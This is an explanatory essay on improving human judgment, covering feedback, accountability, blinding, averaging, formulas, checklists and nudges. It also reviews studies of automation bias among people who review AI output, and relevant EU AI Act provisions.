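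Years in a job are weak evidence of good judgment unless the job has patterns to learn and gives quick, clear feedback. Someone who plays the lottery every week gets that feedback but will never become good at picking numbers, because there is no pattern to learn. Intelligence analysts may face real patterns and still not learn them. According to Kelly and Mandel, the feedback analysts get on their performance, if they get any, is not timely or comprehensive.

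Calibration is easier to achieve than expertise. A lottery player can be perfectly calibrated by quoting the odds printed on the ticket. This helps explain why people's calibration can improve after one session of feedback while their discrimination stays the same.

### Money and accountability

Money can give people a reason to care about accuracy, but unlike feedback, it doesn't show them how they are doing. In the research that Perceptronics reviewed, neither raising the stakes nor warning people about overconfidence reduced it. Offering Wilson's students a prize of dinner for two did not noticeably reduce the influence of the number on the adhesive note. The Good Judgment Project paid its forecasters $150 or $250 a year for taking part, regardless of accuracy, although it published the best scores on leaderboards. People who are already trying cannot use a bonus to work out how biased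 they are. Money could still help when the problem is lack of effort, for example if a reviewer could look up a claim but doesn't bother.

Accountability means that people expect to have to justify themselves to someone, and its effect depends on what they must justify. Psychologists have often found that people judge better when they must explain *how* they reached a judgment than when they answer only for how it turned out. People who expect blame for a bad outcome have a reason to protect themselves. An analyst who says "60%" when she believes 85% is harder to blame if she is wrong, but her forecast is less useful. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident, and related work in which underconfidence was greatest when accountability pressures were probably highest.

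Single outcomes also depend heavily on luck. On the question about a deadly clash at sea, the project's best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with past cases, and went lower as months passed without one. Three weeks before the deadline, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, so a manager who judged the training by this question alone would have had reason to cancel it.

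Accountability for the process can also fail, because people can follow a procedure faithfully and still be wrong, as some analysts were after filling in tables of competing hypotheses. Someone has to check the procedure against results. A proper scoring rule applied to hundreds of forecasts does this fairly, because luck mostly averages out and constant hedging worsens an analyst's score.

### Jobs in which errors surface late or never

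A reviewer who approves a faulty medical summary may hear about it months later, if a doctor complains, or never. If she rejects a sound one, she will probably never find out that it was sound. She gets no feedback on most of her decisions, and she can easily mistake that for success. Ten years of this could make her much more confident without improving her calibration.

To learn from her work, she would have to record how sure she was of each decision when she made it, before hindsight could alter her memory. Someone else would have to establish the right answer for a random sample of her decisions, including her rejections. If the employer checked only the cases that drew complaints, the results would make her look worse than she is on those cases and leave out the rest. She would also need the results while she still remembered what had persuaded her.

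The sample must be fairly large because errors are rare. Suppose she is 95% sure of each summary she approves, but only 90% of them are sound. A check of 40 approvals would turn up about four errors, but a reviewer who really was right 95% of the time would have at least that many about one time in seven, so the result would prove little. A check of 200 would turn up about 20 errors, which a reviewer with 95% accuracy would almost never have. Planting known errors in the summaries she reviews would provide answers sooner. If the employer replaces the AI system, she has to start a new table, because the new system may make different mistakes.

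## Changing the procedure instead of the person

A reviewer needs feedback on many judgments to learn anything from it, and she may never get it. Sometimes changing the task makes the lesson unnecessary. Car buyers in the United States used to compare fuel use in miles per gallon, which misled them. Going from 33 to 50 miles per gallon sounds like a far bigger saving than going from 10 to 11, but each saves about one gallon every 100 miles. Following research by Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, American car labels now also show gallons per 100 miles. A buyer who reads that figure can compare two cars correctly without knowing about the mistake.

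Larrick's *Debiasing* (2004) sorts remedies into motivational ones such as incentives, cognitive ones such as training, and technological ones such as formulas and decision software. Soll and colleagues ask only whether a remedy modifies the person or the environment. They point out that a new environment can prompt better thinking, as a chart of how savings grow might do, or work around the bias without changing it. They count the Save More Tomorrow plan as a change to the environment. Employees in the plan commit part of their *future* pay rises to their pensions, so their pay never drops and they feel no loss, though they dislike losses as much as before.

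Some remedies are hard to classify as changing the person or changing the procedure. Soll and colleagues put averaging and formulas under modifying the person, because people can learn to use them, while Larrick counts formulas as technology. Another example is a remedy for ranges that are too narrow. Asking separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate, instead of for one range, makes the range contain the true figure about 20 percentage points more often. A forecaster can learn to ask herself the three questions, or a form can contain them. The form is more reliable because she doesn't have to remember to ask them.

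### Keeping information from the judge

Blinding means keeping biasing information from the judge instead of asking her to ignore it. Someone who has never heard how a case turned out has no hindsight bias to correct. She doesn't need to notice an influence, want to remove it or know how large it is.

Asking people to ignore biasing information is not enough, as a study of fingerprint examiners shows. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In an experiment that Itiel Dror and colleagues published in 2006, five experienced examiners each received a pair of prints from a colleague, who said it was the FBI's mistaken match but asked them to ignore that and judge only the prints. In fact, each pair came from the examiner's own past casework, and the examiner had declared it a match about five years earlier. Three now said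 the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer. The study was tiny, and no examiners judged their old prints again without the story, so some might have changed their minds anyway, even though all five had once been sure.

An examiner can't be blinded to the suspect's print, because she must compare it with the mark from the crime scene, but the laboratory can control when she sees it. In staged release, also called sequential unmasking, she first studies the mark alone and writes down its features and how clear they are, and then sees the suspect's print. If she saw the print first, she might "find" its features in a smudged mark. If she later revises her description, the record shows that she did so after seeing the print. A case manager who knows the whole file decides what she needs to see and when.

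A confession is evidence of guilt, but it should reach the court only once. Hiding it from the fingerprint examiner loses no information, because the court still hears it. Suppose a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and the prints, judged alone, multiply them by 10. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 40. If the confession sways the examiner, she may report the prints as if they alone multiplied the odds by 40. The court, which also hears the confession, then multiplies the odds by 160.

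In other jobs, the facts that blinding would hide help people do the work. A radiologist who doesn't know where a patient's pain is may overlook a small fracture there. She can read the scan without the history, record what she sees, and then read it again with the history, though this takes longer. Blinding also has to come before people learn the facts, because they can't unlearn them. With a language model, a developer can give the same question to a fresh copy that hasn't seen those facts.

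### Judging before hearing others

Other people's opinions are usually useful, so hiding them permanently would be a waste, but they also act as anchors. In the earlier example, someone who would have estimated 50 said 65 after hearing another person's 80, and couldn't tell how far it had moved her. If she writes down her 50 before hearing the 80, she can see how far she moved, and so can anyone who has to combine the two opinions.

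In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues measured what happens to a group without this protection. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers, and each student estimated every answer five times. When students saw others' estimates between rounds, their own estimates drew closer together, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. These students also became more confident, presumably because they took agreement as a sign of being right.

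People who record an answer first may then cling to it. In the experiment by Scopelliti's team with household objects, people moved only about a fifth of the way towards someone else's guess. If two people are equally good at guessing, and nobody knows whose guess is closer, each should move halfway. The organiser can avoid this problem by averaging the first answers herself.

### Averaging independent judgments

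Suppose three people estimate how many days a repair will take, and their errors are +12, −6 and +3. The error of their average is

(12 − 6 + 3) / 3 = +3

while the typical person is 7 days off. Averaging helps here because the estimates *bracket* the truth, with some too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels. The gain depends on how much the estimates differ from one another:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

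9 = 63 − 54

Now suppose all three have also read a misleading manual that adds 10 days to every estimate. Their errors are +22, +4 and +13, and the error of their average is +13. Nobody is too low any more, so nothing cancels. Asking more people who have read the same manual won't help much either. For n people with independent random errors, the earlier formula for squared error becomes

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance / n

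With a shared bias of 10 days and a variance of 100, one person's estimate has an expected squared error of 200. The average of four people's estimates has an expected squared error of 125, and the average of a hundred has 101.

The formula also shows why it matters to collect the answers separately. If people influence one another, their random errors become correlated, and the second term changes to

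variance × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

where ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. With no shared bias, ten independent people would have an expected squared error of 10. With a correlation of 0.5, they would have 55, which is worse than two independent people.

Even one person can use the method, by answering the same question twice and averaging her answers. She may recall different facts the second time, especially after a delay or if she assumes that her first answer was wrong. According to Soll and colleagues, this typically gives about half the gain of averaging with somebody else's answer. It also tends to work better than picking the answer that seems best, since people are not very good at telling which of their answers is better.

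### Fixed rules and checklists

A decision rule fixes in advance which facts count and how much. A university might score applicants by

score = w₁ × grades + w₂ × test result + w₃ × rating of references

with weights taken from the records of past students. An applicant then gets the same score on a Monday morning as on a Friday afternoon, and the admissions officer's mood has no way in, except through her rating of the references. Soll and colleagues report that such formulas outperform experts in a wide range of settings, even when every fact gets the same weight. Stranger still, a formula that merely imitates an expert's past decisions tends to outperform the expert, because it leaves out the random scatter. But it would also reproduce any bias that the expert showed consistently.

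Formulas have a real but modest advantage over human judgment. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in a small minority.

Rules fail on cases that their makers did not foresee. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people often see exceptions where there are none. In a 1986 experiment described by Soll and colleagues, people who were paid for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on a reliable formula using their own knowledge, and they did worse than people who were not paid. An organisation that allows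 exceptions should therefore record them and later compare them with what the formula would have done.

Checklists are rules about what to do rather than what to conclude. In the best-known test, published in 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes may have contributed. David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted such checklists and found that deaths had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference chance could explain. The hospitals reported that staff nearly always used the checklist, but some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent.

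Surgical checklists mainly guard against forgetting, which is a different problem from bias. A nurse can see whether anyone has counted the sponges, but a box marked "I have considered other diagnoses" works only as a warning, and a doctor who is sure of her diagnosis will tick it honestly. She would have to do more if the form required her to name the most dangerous alternative and the test that would rule it out.

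### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

The largest body of evidence on changing the environment is about *nudges*, which alter how people encounter a choice without removing options or changing incentives much. The most familiar nudge is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. In one company, making pension enrolment the default raised participation by as much as 37 percentage points. Defaults work partly through inertia, but people may also take them as advice or see giving them up as a loss.

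*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (corrected from 0.45), which means the average nudged person would do better than about two thirds of people without the nudge. Defaults had a larger effect, at 0.62. But small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that unsuccessful ones had gone unpublished.

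Two critiques published in 2022 reanalysed the same data. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues) tried three corrections for the missing studies. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues) averaged over several statistical models of how studies go missing.

| Analysis | Correction for missing studies | Average effect |
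|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | None | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Assumes moderate publication bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Assumes severe publication bias | 0.08 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Three methods | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues | Average of several models | 0.04 |

Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is near zero. The Replication Index blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects were positive, and that the models behind the lowest estimates assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost as many nudges do harm as help, and most of the harmful results must have gone unpublished. The published results also fit another account, in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any do harm.

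That is a fair criticism of the corrections. The post's other main argument is weaker. It calculates that nudges with a positive true effect still have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But the positive values in any distribution have a positive average, even if the whole distribution averages zero. A government choosing a nudge needs to know whether that nudge's effect will be positive.

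Some effects are also large because of how researchers measured them. The largest in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, is from a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days. Many customers finished the main dish, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing by that small variation produced a very large effect size. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations.

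*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) provides more useful evidence because it doesn't rely on guesses about unpublished studies. It covers every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, successful or not. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, gives the average effect as 1.4 percentage points in government trials and 8.7 in academic journals. The two sets of trials also differ in other ways. Mertens and colleagues would have excluded most of the studies DellaVigna and Linos analysed, often because they combined several techniques. But 1.4 points is probably a better guide to what an agency can expect from an ordinary nudge than 0.43 standard deviations.

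Combining even more studies has not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes Hu and colleagues' synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, which covered about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but one correction for publication bias put it at 0.29 and another at 0.004. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, pooled nudges with incentives and training, and their average fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction, with wide variation around it. According to Data Colada, averages over such different treatments are meaningless with or without a correction.

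A more basic limitation for anyone trying to improve judgment is that most of these trials measured what people did, such as whether they saved or what they ate, and not whether they judged anything more accurately. A default can make a good outcome common without changing anyone's judgment. It can also do worse than a prompt to think. In a trial that Soll and colleagues describe, 63% of patients overdue for a colonoscopy had the procedure when their letter came with an appointment already booked, compared with 85% when the letter suggested that they call to arrange one. The case for blinding or averaging therefore doesn't depend on how well the average nudge works.

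### What the designer has to know

Someone has to know about a bias before anyone can design a procedure against it. Awareness is more useful to the designer than to the person making the judgment. The students who estimated the number of doctors couldn't see how the ID number had affected their answers, but the researchers could, because they had a control group. A designer can remove the ID number from the form without knowing how large its effect was.

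The bias blind spot is also less of an obstacle, because the designer only has to believe that other people are biased, not admit to a bias of her own. Most people readily believe that others are biased.

The designer of a procedure can still correct for the wrong bias, for example by treating an underconfident team as overconfident. Morewedge and colleagues also note critics' objection that nudges tend to reduce a bias in only one context. A better form for reviewing medical summaries doesn't help the same reviewer when she reads a contract. For rare or unusual decisions, Soll and colleagues recommend teaching people strategies instead. They give the same advice when the designer is incompetent or has a hidden agenda, because people who never notice a default can hardly object to it.

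The people who have to follow the procedure may object too. Larrick counts individual resistance among the main limits on such methods, and here the blind spot does matter, because an examiner who is sure of her own objectivity may find it pointless or insulting to work without the case file. Her laboratory can still require her to describe the mark before she sees the suspect's print, and check the record to see whether she did.

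## Warning and training people who review AI output

People who check an AI system's output have to see it, unlike fingerprint examiners, who can work without knowing that a suspect has confessed. Reviewers often see the system's answer before they have formed their own. The easiest ways to keep them critical are to warn them that the system makes mistakes and to train them in how it works and fails.

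### How automation bias arises

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues distinguished two errors it causes. When a system highlights doubtful passages in medical summaries, a reviewer who misses a wrong dose because the system did not highlight it makes an *omission error*. If she deletes a real allergy because the system highlighted it, she makes a *commission error*. Even experienced pilots made these errors when a previously reliable system gave them wrong guidance, according to Longterm Wiki.

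One cause, Romeo and Conti (2025) explain in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, is that people with a heavy workload focus on the tasks they must do by hand and neglect the automated one, so they are late to notice when the automation fails. This can also happen to someone with only one task if it is demanding enough.

The machine's answer can also replace the search for evidence. A doctor working alone goes through the symptoms and considers several diagnoses. With a diagnosis already on the screen, she may only ask whether it looks plausible, and a wrong diagnosis often does. The harder an answer is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much. In 2012, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues concluded that some people follow wrong advice because they never look at the information that contradicts it, while others look at it but discount it or fail to take it in.

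Reliable systems make the problem worse, because errors become rare and unexpected. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a summary. If one summary in ten is wrong, a reviewer spends 50 minutes checking for each error she could find. If one in 200 is wrong, she spends almost 17 hours. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × harm avoided > cost of checking

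A reviewer who checks less as the system improves may therefore be acting sensibly, and a missed error does not by itself prove that she was biased. But she has to estimate the chance of an error from experience, and she rarely hears about the errors she missed.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

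| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers had invented the suggestions, so we can't infer from the figures how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product.

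### The view that instructions do not help

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. They found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals.

An earlier experiment by Skitka's team was a little more encouraging, because training about automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. The training reduced commission errors but didn't prevent them entirely, so the result doesn't contradict the review. The two errors probably responded differently because people who have learned to distrust a machine's recommendations can check each one that appears, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem when no recommendation appears.

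### Trained physicians with wrong advice

Much of that research used cockpit simulators and control panels. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

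The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

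| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval: 8.3 to 19.7 lower) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval: 10.0 to 26.6 lower) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

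The trial shows that 20 hours of training left physicians vulnerable. It does not show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. To find that out, the researchers would have had to give good and flawed advice to untrained physicians as well, and calculate

effect of training = loss without training − loss with training

If untrained physicians had lost 25 points, the training would have reduced the loss by 11. If they had lost 14, as the trained physicians did, the training would have had no effect. It could even have increased the loss by making physicians more comfortable with the tool.

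The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without it.

Trained physicians can also underuse a good system. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial in Pakistan, 58 physicians completed a similar task after training. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians must have rejected some of its good advice or failed to elicit it. A course that only made them more suspicious might have lowered their scores.

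Shorter training seems to leave the same difficulty. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limitations of AI, ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their rankings better or worse. All the students attended the lecture, so this study can't show what the lecture added either.

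### Warnings about a biased AI

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) compared people who received a warning with people who did not. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For some participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the others, a majority of light cells did. Everyone practised their rule first.

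An AI system, also invented, labelled each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, which all had the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. This stage tested whether they had picked up its bias and would repeat its mistakes.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that it is not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong, averaged over both versions of the rule.

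| Group | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

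The second experiment is the best evidence for warnings, since a general reminder cut errors by almost half. The first experiment provides weaker evidence. Students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. They did not do significantly better than students who read "80% correct", although Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy.

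When they repeated the general warning in the third experiment, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. After it was turned off, people who had read the warning made fewer errors than those who hadn't, but not significantly fewer. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning protected people from acquiring the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. That argument is indirect, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people is inconclusive. But warned people did better after the AI was off in all three experiments, so a modest benefit is plausible.

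The warnings did not make people noticeably worse at samples the AI got right, so in this task they did more than make people suspicious of all its advice. But the task was easy, and correct advice matched what people could see. In the third experiment, people using the AI made almost four errors on the first 60 samples, with or without the warning, while people working alone made about two. Vicente and Matute point out that organisations also use AI to save time and money, or to reduce the effects of fatigue, even when people could do the work better alone.

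Students in the first experiment also estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. Those who had read no figure came closest, at 22.3%, yet they had followed its wrong advice the most. People can know roughly how often a system fails without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

### Why the results seem to differ

Qazi and colleagues found trained physicians vulnerable, while Vicente and Matute found that warnings can help. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The physicians' trial compared good advice with flawed advice, and everyone in it had training. The tissue experiments compared people with and without a warning, and the AI was equally flawed for both groups. In the third tissue experiment, warned people who used the AI had an error rate of 32%, compared with 4% for warned people who didn't use it. They were therefore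 vulnerable despite the warning, just as the physicians were despite their training.

The tissue task still gave a warning a good chance of working. The AI's errors broke a rule that participants had just practised, and anyone who became suspicious only had to look at the cells again. A physician who doubts a diagnosis has the harder task of working out a better one.

Timing may also matter, since the tissue warnings appeared immediately before the task. The participants' lack of expertise could work in either direction, because laypeople may defer more readily to a medical machine but also have fewer habits to change. Stating an exact error rate probably does not explain much. It lowered errors by 16 points in the first experiment, while a general reminder lowered them by about 13 in the second and 3 in the third. The reminder was the same in both, so the difference between those two results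 must be due to something other than wording, perhaps chance.

General warnings have mostly had disappointing results in other studies. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its wrong recommendations. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

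A disclaimer can even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study with 52 participants, some took a disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest and knew its limits. The study is too small to show how common this is.

More specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who told people where an AI system tended to fail. In three different tasks, this helped people check for errors and rely on the system more appropriately. To see why specific information might help, suppose that 10 out of 100 medical summaries contain errors, and that 8 of these are among the 20 summaries about children. A reviewer who has time to check 20 summaries and recognises every error she sees will find two errors on average if she picks summaries at random, but eight if she knows to check the ones about children. However, someone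 has to discover the pattern first, and it may change when the developer updates the system.

### Letting people see the system fail

A reviewer may learn more from catching a system's errors than from reading about them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated control system with an automated adviser. Some of them experienced rare failures of the adviser during training. They later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail, but the training did not eliminate automation bias. The study was small, and checking more thoroughly does not necessarily mean finding more errors.

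First impressions seem to matter too. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early were less inclined to follow it. Because of this effect, they kept the AI's wrong recommendations out of the first ten samples in their own experiments. A trainer could do the opposite and show reviewers the AI's failures first.

This can go too far, since people who see an algorithm err may avoid it even when it does better than they do. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the research centre TRR 318 at Paderborn University, describes a study in which an AI's advice got worse and later improved. Participants noticed the increase in errors and trusted the AI less, but their trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. A reviewer who sees ten failures in an hour of training may learn to expect far too many from a system that fails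 once a week. She also needs practice with correct output, preferably with a realistic share of errors by the end of the course.

A school experiment suggests that practice of this kind can improve judgment without making people reject every answer. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed common problems in the models' answers, predicted whether prompts would work, looked at the results and revised the prompts when necessary.

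Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted deficient prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a deficient prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

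Pupils who attended the workshop were also better at telling whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better. Timetables determined who attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. The two-day delay was short, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether pupils could check facts against other sources, which a reviewer of medical summaries would have to do.

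### AI literacy and overconfidence

*AI literacy* usually means knowing how AI systems work, what they can and cannot do, and how to use them critically. Someone could know all this and still misjudge how well she works with AI. In the school experiment, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict how they behaved with the chatbot.

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes how Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues studied the problem in adults. In their first study, 246 people used AI to answer 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test. They got about three more questions right than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and less accurate about how well they had done.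 A second study, with 452 people, had similar results.

This does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, because people who already think well of their abilities may also claim to know more about AI. But an employer shouldn't treat a high score on an AI-literacy questionnaire as evidence that someone can tell when her AI-assisted work is wrong.

Wrong AI answers can also raise people's confidence. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes Wharton School research in which people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time, yet reported more confidence than people who worked without AI. A reviewer this confident would not feel the need to check anything, and asking her whether she had been careful would not reveal the problem.

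### What the EU AI Act requires

Two provisions of the AI Act are relevant to these findings. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to be designed so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limitations, interpret their output, and override them when necessary, as well as stay aware of automation bias. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers the staff of organisations that provide or use any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk.

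An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It also changed the literacy duty to what A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls an "obligation of means", which means that organisations must take steps towards AI literacy but need not achieve a particular result.

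The evidence gives only limited support to Article 14's duty for overseers to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on AI. Most of the recent warnings told people that the AI could be wrong, not that they might rely on it too much. The training in the experiment by Skitka's team comes closer because it covered automation bias itself, but it did not reduce omission errors. The bias blind spot is another obstacle, because a reviewer can agree that people trust machines too readily and still think that she doesn't.

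Article 14's requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations has better support, provided the developer says where the system fails. Reviewers also need the power to override the system, but that power doesn't help if they haven't noticed the error.

An organisation could take a serious step towards AI literacy under Article 4 and still have staff who miss errors. Few employers will offer more than the 20 hours of training that Qazi's physicians received. Attendance records and questionnaires can't show whether a course works. An employer would have to test people on a mixture of right and wrong outputs and compare staff who have taken the course with staff who haven't.

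Blanchard and colleagues think that a warning offers little legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have also sanctioned lawyers who failed to verify invented citations in the AI-generated filings they submitted.

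## Changing how reviewers work with AI output

A reviewer who knows that an AI system makes mistakes still has to judge its answer, which may already have shaped her view. Her employer can change what she sees, when she sees it and what she must do before she approves it, so she doesn't have to notice for herself that she has begun to rely on the AI too much.

### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

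Doctors sometimes use *cognitive forcing functions*, steps such as a checklist or a pause that make them think at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time because it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

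The researchers tried three forcing designs. One group answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
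|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong advice did great damage, and forcing undid a little under half of it. But forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%:

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

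The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong, so an employer who chooses an interface by satisfaction survey may choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others on the task as a whole, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 points).

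Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This may be because people can't tell from a patient's file whether he will become violent, whereas they can find the bread that the AI missed by looking at the plate again. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

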